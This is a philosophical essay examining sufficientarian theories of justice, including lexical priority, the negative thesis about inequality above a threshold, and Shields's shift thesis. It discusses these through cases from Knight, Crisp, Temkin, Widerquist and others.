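Lexical priority is attractive because it prevents the small pleasures of a large majority from outweighing the interests of people who lack enough, and because nobody has to say how much a unit below the line is worth in units above it. When there is enough for everyone to reach the line, it works as a floor, and society can pursue other aims once everyone has reached it. Bossert and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred maximising total utility with a floor both to maximising it without one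 and to maximising the position of the worst off.

The difficulty comes when helping people below the threshold is expensive. Rare diseases and accidents will always leave some people below any reasonable threshold. If medicine could improve their lives even slightly at enormous cost, lexical priority would require us to pay for it, even though little might be left for anyone else. Knight calls this kind of problem excessiveness and distinguishes four forms of it. In all his examples, the threshold is 100.

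His simplest case concerns the size of the benefit. One person can be at 200 and another at 99, or both can be at 100. Under lexical priority we should choose the second outcome, in which one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain 1. That outcome is also perfectly equal, which may make it look better, but a sufficientarian who puts having enough before equality can't use its equality as a reason to choose it.

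Crisp could reply that only nontrivial benefits to people below the line have absolute priority, and that the step from 99 to 100 may be trivial. Knight answers that at some point a tiny increase in a benefit must then turn it from one that counts for almost nothing into one that outweighs any gain above the line. This seems right, since Crisp's reply only moves the problem to slightly larger benefits.

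The case about the number of beneficiaries compares two outcomes. In the first, ten people are at 200 and one is at 99; in the second, all eleven are at 100. Lexical priority again ranks the second outcome higher, although ten people lose 100 units each and one person gains 1. The ranking would be the same if the ten people were ten billion.

Crisp and Huseby distrust this way of adding up benefits because it seems to allow a great many minor disappointments to outweigh one person's agony. Knight replies with the case of an airport that could replace a shabby terminal. Ten million passengers a year would have shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably suffer serious injuries. He thinks building the terminal would be justified. Not everyone will agree, and it may matter that nobody knows in advance who will be hurt. But his objection doesn't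 depend on this example. Each of the ten people stands to lose a hundred times as much as the eleventh person stands to gain, so their interests are not trivial ones that matter only in large numbers.

Knight's other two cases are about fairness. Half the population are "saints", who work tirelessly at jobs that benefit others, and half are "sinners", who had the same abilities but chose to waste them or even burned down their own houses. The saints deserve 200 units each and the sinners 90. In one outcome, the saints get 200 and the sinners 99; in the other, the saints get 100 and the sinners 200. Lexical priority favours the second, because everyone then has enough. Average welfare differs by only half a unit between the outcomes, so the case separates the question of desert from that of how much welfare there is.

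Readers who don't believe in desert can dismiss this case. Others may think that people keep their claim to enough whatever they have done. The opposite policy, putting responsibility first, is also troubling because it could abandon anyone who became destitute through a bad choice. But one can reject that policy and still deny that one more unit for the sinners justifies halving what the saints receive.

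The last case concerns distribution above the threshold. Three people can be at 200, 200 and 99, or at 300, 100 and 100. The totals are 499 and 500. Lexical priority favours the second outcome, in which the third person gains 1 unit while 100 units pass from the second person to the first. Inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, is about twice as high in that outcome. Adding a principle of equality above the line would not change the ranking, because under lexical priority that principle applies only between outcomes that are equally good below the line, and these are not.

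### Weighing sufficiency against other aims

The natural response, which Knight recommends, is to give up lexical priority. In his crude version, a unit below the line is worth 101 and a unit above it is worth 1. This weight is still too high for his first case. Moving from 200 and 99 to 100 and 100 loses 100 units above the line and gains one below it, so the second outcome ranks higher, by 101 to 100. It would rank lower if the weight were 50. In the case of the eleven people, even a weight of 101 is low enough, because the ten lose 1,000 units between them.

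In the other two cases, lowering the weight doesn't help as long as it stays positive. The total above the line is the same in both outcomes, for the saints and sinners and for the three people, so the extra unit below the line decides which outcome is better. To get Knight's preferred answers, we must add aims of desert and equality, or give priority to the worse off above the line as well. Knight suggests a theory with four aims: that people have enough or come close to it, that there is more welfare overall, that the worse off do better, and that people's shares reflect their responsibility. Like prioritarians, supporters of this theory must explain how much priority the worse off have, but they must also explain where the line is and how much more it matters to reach it.

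The response also gives up the guarantee that made lexical priority attractive. With a weight of 50, taking a person from 100 to 0 counts as a loss of 5,000, so giving one extra unit each to 5,001 people who already have enough would outweigh it. We could avoid this result by weighting small gains to well-off people less as their number grows, as Crisp has suggested, but this would add another part to the theory.

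A gentler version also gives up the jump at the line. In *Sufficiency or Priority?* (2006), Benbaji describes a "weak" sufficientarianism in which people below the threshold have more priority the worse off they are, and this priority falls smoothly to zero as they approach it. The size of benefits and the number of people who receive them count everywhere. On this view we should clearly help the five, since the one at 9 has almost no priority left. But reaching 10 then has no special importance, because the threshold is only the point where priority reaches zero.

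Lasse Nielsen, in a criticism of Shields that Axelsen and colleagues summarise, sees a dilemma here. If we weigh sufficiency against other principles, its role may become minuscule, and if we give it absolute priority, the old objections apply again. We can escape the dilemma, since a weight of 50 avoids Knight's first two results and still gives people below the line a great deal of priority. But the idea of having enough gives us no reason to choose 50 over 20 or 90.

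## The rich and the super-rich: does inequality matter once everyone has enough?

Even when everyone has reached the threshold, some people may be far better off than others. The negative thesis implies that we then have no egalitarian or prioritarian reason to favour those who have less. The best-known example used to support the thesis involves wine for the residents of Beverly Hills.

### Lafite for the Rich or Latour for the Super-rich

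Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, reaches this case while looking for a version of prioritarianism that he could accept. On his initial scale, raising someone from level 1 to level 2 is worth 100, the next step is worth 99, and so on down to 1 for the step from 100 to 101, the highest possible level. Suppose we can either relieve the pain of ten people at level 1, raising each to 51, or give a very good chocolate to each of 15,000 people at 98, raising each to 99. The pain relief is worth 37,750 and the chocolates 45,000, so a prioritarian who uses these weights must give out the chocolates. Different weights would only change how many chocolates are needed to outweigh the pain relief.

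A prioritarian could avoid this result by giving less weight to the number of people who benefit the better off those people are. Crisp tests this revision with the following figures, which represent welfare, not money.

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 80 | 90 |
| The Rich get Lafite 1982 | 82 | 90 |
| The Super-rich get Latour 1982 | 80 | 92 |

On Crisp's scale the Lafite is worth 410 in total. (He writes 390, apparently a slip.) If the discount for numbers is steep enough, the Latour is worth less than the Lafite even though 10,000 people would enjoy it, so the ten Rich come first. Crisp finds that absurd. He then draws the much stronger conclusion that being worse off gives people at these levels no priority at all. Even if the two groups were the same size and gained the same amount, he would see no reason to favor either.

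The figures alone don't support this conclusion. Without the discount, the Latour is worth 210,000 on Crisp's scale, so an ordinary prioritarian would give it to the Super-rich. The absurd result comes from the discount, which a prioritarian can reject if they accept the result about chocolates. That leaves the version with equal groups and equal gains, where Crisp relies on readers to share his intuition.

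Crisp explains the intuition by imagining an impartial spectator who enters into everyone's position. A merely benevolent spectator would care equally about every unit of welfare, as a utilitarian does. Crisp thinks a virtuous spectator would also be compassionate, and so would care more about people the worse off they are, provided they are badly off. This concern ends once a person can live a sufficiently good life. Nontrivial benefits to people below that point have absolute priority over benefits to people above it, and nobody above it has priority over anyone else above it. He thinks utilitarianism may be the right view above that point, in which case the Super-rich should get the wine because there are more of them.

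We can feel compassion for a flourishing person with a severe headache. Crisp calls this "mere" benevolence and reserves the word "compassion" for the special weight we give to the badly off. This makes his theory consistent, but we must then know who counts as badly off before we can say where compassion ends.

Fairness may be another reason to put the worse off first. Crisp tries to cast doubt on it by suggesting that it began as envy. On this account, people envy those who are better off, sympathy extends the feeling to cases that don't involve them, and over time it turns into a principle. Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, replies that a judgement may be correct even if it comes from an inappropriate attitude. Vandamme also suspects some sufficientarians of an unconscious bias, because people who have more than enough, including most professional philosophers, benefit if justice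 requires only sufficiency.

### Andrea, Becky and the $20 bill

The philosopher Larry Temkin defends egalitarianism as a concern for comparative fairness, on which it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) argues that the names "rich" and "super-rich" in Crisp's case mislead us. We picture one film star who makes $1 million per picture and another who makes $20 million, and assume that neither lacks anything. If we then see no reason to favour the first, this may be because we have stopped thinking of her as worse off.

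Temkin adds that an egalitarian could even agree with Crisp about the wine. In the real world both groups are far above the median. If inequality is measured by adding up everyone's distance from the median, giving two more units to a Rich person therefore increases it as much as giving two more to a Super-rich person.

In *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, Crisp (2003) accepts that the names are unfortunate but says that the two groups in his Beverly Hills case are the whole population, and that we should imagine a god raining wine on one of them. The median there is 90, and giving wine to the Rich does reduce inequality, so the egalitarian can't escape the case in this way.

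Temkin gives the example of his two daughters, Andrea and Becky. Both have deep friendships, rewarding projects and long, healthy lives ahead of them, but Andrea is slightly better off in every respect. She is also luckier, and always finds a $20 bill on her weekly walk. Becky walks more often and looks just as carefully, but never finds one. If Temkin saw a bill while out with them, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed so that Becky could find it. He thinks this would be fairer, though he doesn't think Becky needs compassion.

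Crisp agrees that it would be better for Becky to find the bill, but only because the experience would be new to her and she would enjoy it more. This reply works as long as the example leaves open how much each daughter would gain. If we stipulate that they would gain the same amount, anyone who still favours Becky must appeal to priority or equality.

Temkin separates the prioritarian and egalitarian views by changing how other people fare. In one version, Andrea and Becky are by far the best off among millions of people. In another, they are by far the worst off. In a third, Andrea is the best off and Becky the worst off. A prioritarian thinks Becky's finding the bill is equally desirable in all three, because she is equally well off in each. An egalitarian thinks it is more desirable when she is at the bottom. Temkin finds the egalitarian judgement compelling but admits that not everyone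 will.

Crisp answers by changing the example again. Temkin now has a bad back and can't hide the bill or pick it up, but he could kick it into a fast-flowing stream before Andrea reaches it. This would stop the gap between the sisters from growing but would benefit nobody. On Temkin's view he has some reason to kick it, although he can add that other considerations outweigh that reason. A prioritarian has no reason to kick it.

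So a reader who would steer the bill towards Becky, but sees nothing in favour of the stream, should conclude that priority, not equality, matters above the threshold. They must still explain why the worse off should come first when nobody is badly off. Temkin observes that a prioritarian who answers "because she is worse off" is only asserting what Crisp challenges.

### The charge of indifference

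Casal's central objection to the negative thesis is that its defenders have not shown why "how unequally additional resources are distributed" should stop mattering once nobody falls short (quoted in Deveaux 2017, *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism in Light of Evidence of Inequality's Harms*). Casal's 2007 article is usually cited for the contrast between the super-rich and people who barely have enough. If both are above the line, an upper-limit sufficientarian has no distributive objection to the gap between them. In Farrelly's summary, Casal concludes that sufficiency can supplement equality and priority but not replace them. According to Axelsen, Nielsen and Vandamme (2017), few theorists have been willing to say that inequalities above the threshold do not matter to justice.

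The objection covers several kinds of case, which support different conclusions. In his 2016 book, Shields objects that upper-limit sufficientarians can't condemn some regressive policies, meaning policies that demand more from the worse off than from the better off, when both have enough. Suppose the threshold is 100, one person is at 110 and another at 300, and the government must take 8 units of welfare from one of them. The total loss is the same either way, and both will still have enough. If it seems worse to take the units from the person at 110, total welfare can't be the reason, so the case supports priority or equality.

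Another of Shields's examples shows much less. Six people could all be at the threshold of 5, or five could be at 1,000 and the sixth at 5. The unequal outcome is better for five people and worse for nobody, but upper-limit sufficientarianism by itself gives no reason to prefer it. This seems wrong simply because more welfare is better. Equality counts in favour of the other outcome. A sufficientarian can therefore meet the objection by also aiming to increase total welfare once everyone has enough, which both Frankfurt and Crisp allow.

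The contrast between the super-rich and people who barely have enough is harder to classify. Some readers may object to the gap itself, while others may want the poorer people to have more because they suspect that these people don't really have enough.

In *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (2017), Lasse Nielsen, a political theorist who defends upper-limit sufficientarianism, rejects the example with six people. If someone at level 5 has a stable income, decent housing, good physical and mental health, an autonomous life and good prospects for their children, then someone at 1,000 must have the welfare that comes from having all this two hundred times over. Nielsen thinks this is meaningless, and calls the mistake the "illusion of numbers". A person can have two hundred times as much money as another, but critics of sufficiency rarely measure how well off people are by money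 alone.

Shields answers that he chose large numbers only to make the point vivid, and that smaller ones would do. If people above the line can be better or worse off, numbers can represent this, and it would be odd for numbers to make sense below the line but not above it. Shields also points out that, on Nielsen's view, huge inequalities among people who have enough would not matter even if they were possible. So denying that they are possible does not defend the view, just as denying that slavery would ever maximise utility does not defend utilitarianism.

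Shields has the stronger argument. Nielsen is right that we have little idea what a life two hundred times as good would be like, and we should distrust intuitions about it. But the tax example involves only two people who both have enough, one of whom has better health, closer friendships and more interesting work than the other.

### A higher line, and the problem of the social maximum

Sufficientarians can also respond by moving the threshold for having enough. According to Nielsen, a threshold as high as full contentment makes mild dissatisfaction count as a deficiency alongside hunger, while one as low as basic needs makes enormous inequalities above it irrelevant. Huseby (2020) proposes using different thresholds for the positive and negative theses. As Hickey (2023) explains in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, the level above which justice makes no further demands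 may be much higher than the level it is especially important for people to reach.

Huseby's view answers many of the usual examples. Hickey compares a person who is barely above the sufficiency threshold with a billionaire who has everything they ever dreamed of. On Huseby's view, the poorer person can still be below the upper threshold and so have a claim that the billionaire lacks. Only gaps among people above the upper threshold are irrelevant on this view. The Beverly Hills example involves gaps of this kind, and the negative thesis is most plausible there.

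However, Huseby gives people below the upper line absolute priority over people above it, which leads to a problem that the political theorist Karl Widerquist had described ten years earlier. Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, makes three factual assumptions:

- A society can give every healthy person enough income.
- It can't prevent or cure every illness, accident and crime that leaves people without enough, even if it spends everything it has.
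- Spending more on health and safety will always help some of these people.

Suppose the government can lower the speed limit by one mile per hour. Drivers who have enough lose a little convenience, and a few people avoid death or serious injury. If no number of trivial benefits to the well off can outweigh a serious harm to someone who would fall below the line, the government must lower the limit. For the same reason, it must keep lowering the limit until the roads are completely safe, there are no cars left, or the economic damage pushes more people below the line than the lower limit saves. Widerquist applies the same reasoning to Crisp's chocolates. Lorries that carry chocolate sometimes hit people, so anyone who thinks chocolates can never outweigh serious pain must support closing the chocolate industry.

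Each loss is trivial, but together they use up everything people have above the line, so the guaranteed minimum becomes the most anyone can have. Raising the line doesn't solve this, since the higher line would then become the maximum. The best-off people would all be equal, although sufficientarians usually expect them to differ a great deal.

A sufficientarian might reply that we should judge whether people have enough by their prospects before anyone gets hurt. A driver who accepts a tiny risk of injury in return for a faster journey may still have good enough prospects. This reply helps with speed limits, but not with people who already have a rare disease that society could relieve at great expense.

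Like Knight's cases, Widerquist's argument counts against absolute priority for people below the line, but it does not show that equality or priority matters among people above it. Someone could give each unit of benefit above the line the same small weight, whoever receives it, which would allow some chocolates while society still spends heavily on medicine. This view avoids the social maximum and is compatible with the negative thesis as Casal defines it.

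### Gaps that leave someone without enough

Sufficientarians can also explain why inequality troubles us by arguing that a gap between two people may leave one with too little in absolute terms. Axelsen and Nielsen build their theory around this idea in *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*. In their view, a person has enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life, which include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. A person must have enough in each area, so plenty of one good can't make up for a lack of another.

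Axelsen and Nielsen imagine two societies with the same level of welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has sufficient freedom in all the central areas of life. In Squandaria, many people lack adequate health, education or respect, but they make up the lost welfare through excellent opportunities for counting blades of grass. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is the better society, and that nobody can demand opportunities to count grass as a matter of justice.

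In some areas of life, people have enough only if their shares are equal or nearly equal, because having much less than others reduces a person's own freedom. For example, a citizen with one vote has little political influence if a neighbour has a thousand, even though one vote would be enough if everyone had one. Huseby makes a similar point about contentment, arguing that people may reasonably judge their own lives partly by how welfare is distributed around them.

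This reply explains many objections to inequality without treating equality as valuable in itself. It can't explain why it would be fair for Becky to find the $20 bill, since she is under no pressure and doesn't know about her sister's luck. It also makes the sufficientarian's case for reducing inequality depend on evidence about how inequality affects people.

### Heart disease in the civil service

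The best evidence that Deveaux cites comes from the Whitehall studies of British civil servants. The first, which began in 1967, covered more than 18,000 men aged 20 to 64. Men in the lower ranks had three times the rate of heart disease of those in the highest, though the researchers had expected the most disease at the top. The difference remained significant after they controlled for age and for factors such as smoking and obesity, which accounted for only about a third of the variation in deaths from heart disease. A second study, which included women and covered more than 10,000 civil servants aged 35 to 55, also found that low job status predicted a much higher risk. All these people earned well above the poverty line. The researchers attributed the difference to greater chronic stress and less control over work.

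On social trust, Deveaux cites a 2010 study by Frank Elgar and Nicole Aitken, which used data from 48,641 adults in 33 rich and middle-income countries. People in countries with more income inequality reported less trust, even after allowing for average income and differences between the samples.

These studies are observational, so they can't establish cause as firmly as experiments can. The Whitehall researchers also compared job ranks, which differ in authority and security as well as pay. A sufficientarian might therefore say that the harm comes from stressful jobs rather than inequality. Deveaux replies that status hierarchies and low control at work are pervasive features of inequality in capitalist countries, so treating them as separate is misleading. This is a fair point about policy, although a government might still improve junior jobs without narrowing the pay gap.

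The larger problem for Deveaux's argument is that people can be above the poverty line without having enough. A junior official with a decent salary, chronic stress and a diseased heart may well be below a threshold for health or welfare. On Axelsen and Nielsen's view, this is a clear case of duress and gives us a sufficientarian reason to reduce inequality. Deveaux's evidence is more damaging to Frankfurt, who defines having enough in terms of money and advises us to focus on poverty instead of inequality. But even he accepts that inequality can have bad effects, and evidence of those effects can't show that inequality is bad in itself.

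Some of the harm may also fall on people who remain above every plausible threshold. A well-off person in a low-trust society might have a welfare level of 140 instead of 150. Sufficientarians who care about total welfare above the threshold can count that loss, unlike those who think nothing above it matters.

### Eighty years and eight hundred

MacAskill and Moorhouse mention a future in which some people live short natural lives and others very long enhanced ones. Suppose the short lives last 80 years and the long ones 800, and all are good throughout. Crisp thinks eighty years of high-quality life is "enough, and plausibly more than enough, for any being". He is somewhat hesitant, though, because he wonders whether a spectator who knew of trillions of much better lives elsewhere would set the threshold for enough higher.

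If a treatment could give ten more good years either to someone who would otherwise die at 80 or to someone who would otherwise die at 800, Crisp would see no reason of justice to favour the first. A prioritarian would favour the first because that person has had the worse life, and an egalitarian would do so to reduce the inequality between them. The choice resembles the one between Andrea and Becky, but far more is at stake, and many people who don't care which of the two women gets a $20 bill will find it hard to treat the two patients alike.

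Nielsen's worry about numbers is also weaker here. Eight hundred years may not be ten times as good as eighty, but we know the extra years would contain more work, more friendships and more children's lives to follow.

Much depends on why some lives are short. Temkin sees no unfairness when people are worse off through their own free and informed choice, so he need not object if the short-lived could have had the treatment but preferred a natural life. He would object if they couldn't afford it, or if their parents had made an irreversible choice for them. Axelsen and Nielsen would ask how the long-lived affect everyone else's opportunities. If the long-lived hold the important offices for centuries and bring several lifetimes of experience to every competition for a job, the short-lived may lack sufficient freedom to succeed. This objection would not apply if the two groups lived apart and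 left each other alone.

We could also judge how fortunate people are by the lives that were open to them. Crisp discusses a proposal of this kind from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who uses it to explain why a contented dog is not unfortunate, although its life contains much less than ours. By this standard, dying at 80 might be no misfortune if nobody can live much longer, but a serious one if a treatment could have given the person 720 more years. Crisp is inclined to use absolute levels of welfare instead, which would make the two deaths equally bad.

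Banning the treatment would remove the inequality, and an egalitarian must count that in the ban's favour, even though the ban would take 720 years from each long-lived person and give nobody else any extra time. Sharing the treatment would also remove the inequality, but the case for sharing it doesn't depend on fairness or priority, because each person who went without would miss 720 good years.

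## The good enough parent: how reasons can change at the threshold

Suppose a couple are raising their daughter fairly well, and another family would raise her somewhat better. Most people think the couple should keep custody, but that parents who do badly enough should lose it. Holding both views requires some idea of an upbringing that is good enough without being the best available. Shields uses this case to show how our reasons can change at a threshold.

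### When a better guardian is available

Shields, in *How bad can a good enough parent be?* (2020), rejects the two usual ways of setting the threshold. One would give the child to whoever would serve her interests best, and the other would let parents keep custody unless they abuse or neglect her. He defends the Dual Comparative View, on which an upbringing is good enough if the child's loss, compared with the best alternative, matters no more than the parents' interest in raising her.

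Suppose we score upbringings by how well they serve the child. The best alternative scores 80, and the parents' interest counts as much as a 10-point loss to the child. An upbringing that scores 70 or more is then good enough, so a couple at 72 would keep their daughter, while a couple at 65 would lose her. But if the best alternative scored only 60, the couple at 65 would be the best guardians available, and even a couple at 50 would keep custody.

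The score for the alternative must include the harm of moving the child. A family that would have scored 90 if it had raised a girl from birth may score only 75 if she has to leave her home at eight. Shields expects this harm to be smaller for very young children, so parents who are good enough for an eight-year-old might not have been good enough when she was a baby.

The philosopher Anca Gheaus agrees that adequate parents should not lose custody merely because someone better is willing to take over, but she denies that the parents' interests can be the reason. Normally, we may exercise authority over adults only with their consent or for their own good. Children can't consent, so Gheaus thinks authority over them must serve their interests. She suggests that secure custody does serve those interests. Shields replies that if security matters that much to the child, the other family is not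 the better alternative. This answers Gheaus for a single child, but a general rule that protects adequate parents could benefit children as a whole even if a few would do better elsewhere.

On authority, Shields answers that democratic governments exercise power over each citizen in the interests of all. He adds that a young child, unlike a competent adult, has to be under somebody's control, and that parents may sometimes change jobs or move house even if this is somewhat worse for their children. Gheaus has also argued that parental rights should go to the best available parent, and Shields addresses this view directly in *Won't Somebody Please Think of the Parents?*

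If Shields is right, the balance of reasons about custody changes at a score of 70. Below 70, the child's interest in a better home outweighs her parents' interest in raising her, and above it the parents' interest outweighs hers. Her interest still counts above 70, so if free advice could help her parents improve from 75 to 80, they would have good reason to take it.

"Good enough" here means good enough to keep custody. Unlike a threshold for health or contentment, this threshold depends on what other people could offer. In a place with no decent alternatives, a score of 30 might pass, though nobody would say that the child has enough.

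### A break in the curve

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) proposed that the nature of our reasons shifts once people have enough, which he called "the overlooked grain of truth in sufficientarianism". His 2016 book *Just Enough* defines sufficientarianism by two claims. The positive thesis is that we have weighty reasons, not merely instrumental ones, to secure at least enough of some good or goods. The shift thesis is that the marginal weight of our reasons for giving people more has "a discontinuity in the rate of change" once they have enough.

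The marginal weight is how strongly our reasons favour giving a person one more unit of the good. It may depend on how much the person already has, so we can draw it as a curve. Its rate of change is the slope of that curve. The thesis therefore requires the slope to change abruptly at the threshold. Here are three possible curves, with the threshold at 10:

| Level of the person | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
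|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight with a steady decline | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Weight with a kink at 10 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Weight with a jump at 10 | 12 | 11 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

The steady decline has the same slope everywhere, so there is no shift. In the kinked curve, the weight falls by 2 per level up to 10 and by 1 per level after that. In the curve with a jump, the weight falls by 1 per level on both sides of 10 but drops suddenly at 10, where the slope is undefined.

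A prioritarian curve can flatten gradually as people become better off, and it has no shift as long as its slope never changes abruptly. On Crisp's initial scale, for example, each step up is worth one less than the last.

Shields often says that our reasons change once people have enough, but he needs the technical version to distinguish his view from prioritarianism. If any change in weight counted as a shift, every level on a prioritarian curve would be a threshold. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has similarly suggested that prioritarianism has many small shifts and that Shields's view is a minimal version with only one. Under the technical definition, a smooth prioritarian curve has no shifts, even though the weight changes at every level.

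Under this definition, a view can be both prioritarian and sufficientarian. All three curves in the table give more weight to people at lower levels, as prioritarians do. Shields calls the kind with a break "non-uniform prioritarianism" and counts it as sufficientarian, because only a threshold can explain the break.

He gives two arguments that such breaks exist. One appeals to reasons that people can satisfy completely, and the other to conflicts between values.

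### Reasons that stop applying once they are met

If I need money for a bus ticket, I have a reason to get the fare. Once I have it, that reason doesn't support getting more, although I may want more money for other things. Shields calls such reasons satiable, adapting an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. Raz calls a principle satiable if people can meet its demands so fully that nothing could satisfy it more. A demand for the greatest possible happiness is not satiable, because there could always be more happiness.

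Not every satiable reason supports sufficientarianism. In *The Principle of Sufficient Autonomy*, Shields (2017) says the reason must also be weighty, non-egalitarian and non-instrumental. The reason to have the bus fare fails the last test, since the fare matters only as a means of catching the bus. If having enough mattered only as a means, a full account of justice could leave it out.

His main example is autonomy, which he defines as living by one's own authentic judgements. People have enough of it when they are well informed, can give reasons for their views, and are disposed to exchange reasons with others in public discussion. We have reason to secure this much because people should form their beliefs about the good life freely. Above this threshold, more autonomy might still make them happier, but that is a different reason for providing it.

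Suppose that people need 10 units of autonomy to be free. Our reason to make them free gives each unit below 10 a weight of 20 and each unit above it a weight of 0. Our reason to make them happier gives every unit a weight of 3. A unit's total weight therefore drops from 23 to 3 at the threshold, so there is a shift even though autonomy above 10 still counts for something.

Shields uses this principle to defend compulsory schooling against parents in traditional communities who want to withdraw their children. He accepts that a child can flourish in such a community without much autonomy. Since an argument from welfare alone may therefore not persuade these parents, he argues that being free matters too.

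A satiable reason need not produce a break, however. The squared shortfall rule, which squares each person's shortfall from the threshold, does produce one. If the threshold is 10, the weight of a small addition is twice the person's shortfall. This is 4 at level 8, 2 at level 9 and 0 at level 10, where the weight suddenly stops falling. But if we cube the shortfalls, the weight is three times the square of the shortfall, which is 12 at level 8, 3 at level 9 and only 0.03 at level 9.9. The weight falls more and more gradually as the person nears level 10, so its slope doesn't change abruptly there.

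Someone who used the cubed rule and gave no weight to gains above 10 would accept both of Casal's theses, but their view would involve no shift in the technical sense. Shields says only that satisfying a reason is "likely" to cause a shift. His further claim, that the negative thesis always specifies a shift, is too strong by his own definition. He could repair it by saying that a shift occurs whenever some reason stops applying at the threshold. This would still exclude the usual kind of prioritarianism, on which the reason to benefit people weakens but never stops applying.

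Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, likes the idea of sufficient autonomy but finds it underspecified. Shields might mean that autonomy itself can be complete. Freedom from coercion perhaps can be, but a person could always have more options or reason a little better. Even if such gains stop making a practical difference at some point, that point is so high that we would have little reason to provide more. The principle would then look like the upper-limit view that Shields wants to avoid. Shields might instead mean that our reason to provide autonomy is complete at some lower level, in which case he should say what that level is.

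Huseby finds several answers in the book. One passage concerns a house buyer who doesn't know the risks of a purchase but knows how to find them out. Huseby thinks that a buyer who only needs to call a surveyor is already fully autonomous for practical purposes, so there is nothing left to distribute. Another passage sets the threshold at the level of autonomy a person needs for us to respect their answer when we ask whether they want more. This seems too low, since severely oppressed people with very few options can answer that question perfectly well.

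Shields replies that he means the lower level. People can have more autonomy than freedom requires, and we may have other reasons to give them more. Huseby also asks whether autonomy is only a means if it matters because it contributes to freedom. Shields answers that autonomy is an irreplaceable part of freedom, so a full account of justice must include it. This is a good answer, and it distinguishes autonomy from the bus fare.

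Shields says that a moral principle can be vague about the exact level and still be true. There may well be a break in the curve even if we can't say where it is. But people may also become free gradually, over a range of levels, and then the reason could fade as it does under the cubed rule. So he still needs to explain why the reason should stop abruptly.

### A clash of two values

A threshold can also arise when two values conflict, as they do in the custody case. In *A Good Enough Upbringing*, Shields (2017) suggests that it may be best to promote one value sufficiently and then the other. He presents this as a middle course between giving one value absolute priority and reducing one to the other, and as more principled than weighing them by intuition in each case.

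In his 2017 reply, he describes the idea with two reasons for giving a person more of some good. One weakens as the person gets more of it, and the other always has a weight of 5. For example, if the first reason has a weight of 12/(1 + *x*), where *x* is the amount the person has, the two are equal when 1 + *x* = 12/5, or *x* = 1.4.

Whether there is a shift at 1.4 depends on how the reasons combine:

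| Amount the person has | Weakening reason | Constant reason | Stronger reason alone | Both added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1.4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

If only the stronger reason counts, the weight falls until it reaches 5 and then stays there. Its slope is about −2.08 just below 1.4 and 0 just above it, so the curve has a kink. If the weights add up, the slope is about −2.08 on both sides, so the curve is smooth, with no kink at 1.4.

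Shields writes as if only the stronger reason determines what to do. He says that the weakening reason can "outweigh" the constant one at low levels, that the constant one will later be "decisive", and that the crossover is a shift. The advice to promote one value and then the other also fits this reading. Nielsen understands him in much the same way, and redraws the shift as two separate lines, one taking over from the other.

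However, both of these reasons favour giving this person another unit, and reasons on the same side usually strengthen each other. Suppose Ann is at 1.4, so two reasons of weight 5 favour giving her the next unit, while a single reason of weight 6 favours giving it to Bob. If only one of Ann's reasons counts, Bob should get the unit, by 6 to 5, but if their weights add up, Ann should get it, by 10 to 6. Unless Ann's two reasons are the same reason described twice, it is hard to see why we should ignore one of them.

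In the custody case the reasons do conflict, but that doesn't produce a kink either. The best alternative scores 80, so the child would gain 80 minus her present score if she moved. After we subtract 10 for the parents' interest, the balance in favour of moving her falls steadily, from 5 at a score of 65 to 0 at 70 and −5 at 75. Only the decision changes suddenly at 70, because a judge must either move the child or leave her where she is.

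Shields could reply that he needs only a sudden change in what we should do, but such changes are too common to define a distinctive view. A utilitarian funding a hospital will stop when the next pound would do more good elsewhere, and this doesn't make her a sufficientarian. The stopping point also depends on the competing reason. If the constant reason weighed 4 instead of 5, the crossover would move from 1.4 to 2, although nothing about the person or the good had changed.

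The custody case plausibly explains when parents should keep their children, but it doesn't support the exact shift thesis unless the weaker reason counts for nothing. Satiable reasons support it better, because when a reason stops abruptly, the total weight drops even if we add up all the reasons that remain.

### Can other reasons outweigh having enough?

Nielsen objects that Shields says too little about how the reason to bring people up to the threshold compares with our other reasons. Suppose the threshold is 2. One person is at 3 and has always acted prudently, while another is at 1.5 and has been reckless. If we care about responsibility, we might benefit the prudent person even though only the reckless one lacks enough. Nielsen thinks a sufficientarian shouldn't allow this.

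He presses the point with three outcomes for six people, adapted from Shields's book. The threshold is 5:

- A: five people are at 1,000 and one is at 3.
- B: all six are at 5.
- C: one person is at 280, four are at 5 and one is at 4.

Under lexical priority, B is best because nobody falls short. Shields finds it more intuitive to rank A first, then C, then B. Nielsen says Shields must give up either this ranking or the strong priority that makes sufficiency attractive.

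There are other options. Suppose that each unit above the threshold has a weight of 1. If each unit below it has a weight of 50, we get Shields's ranking. If the weight is 1,000, A is still best, but B beats C, because one person's gain of 275 no longer makes up for another's loss of one unit below the threshold. B comes first only if the weight is above 2,487.5. A weight of 1,000 therefore gives units below the threshold strong but not lexical priority.

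Shields accepts that other reasons can outweigh sufficiency. He thinks Nielsen's restriction would confine the name "sufficientarian" to implausible views. If we restricted the name "egalitarian" in the same way, it would apply only to people who put equality above everything else, and all of them would face the Levelling Down Objection. Shields is right about the name, but he doesn't say how much weight sufficiency should have, and the ranking in this example depends entirely on that weight.

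Nielsen also argues that sufficientarians don't need the shift. They can say that above some absolute level of well-being, further resources bring no benefit that is relevant to justice, so no new reasons have to take over when people reach the threshold. Shields rejects this because he thinks the objection to ignoring inequality above the threshold will always have force against the negative thesis.

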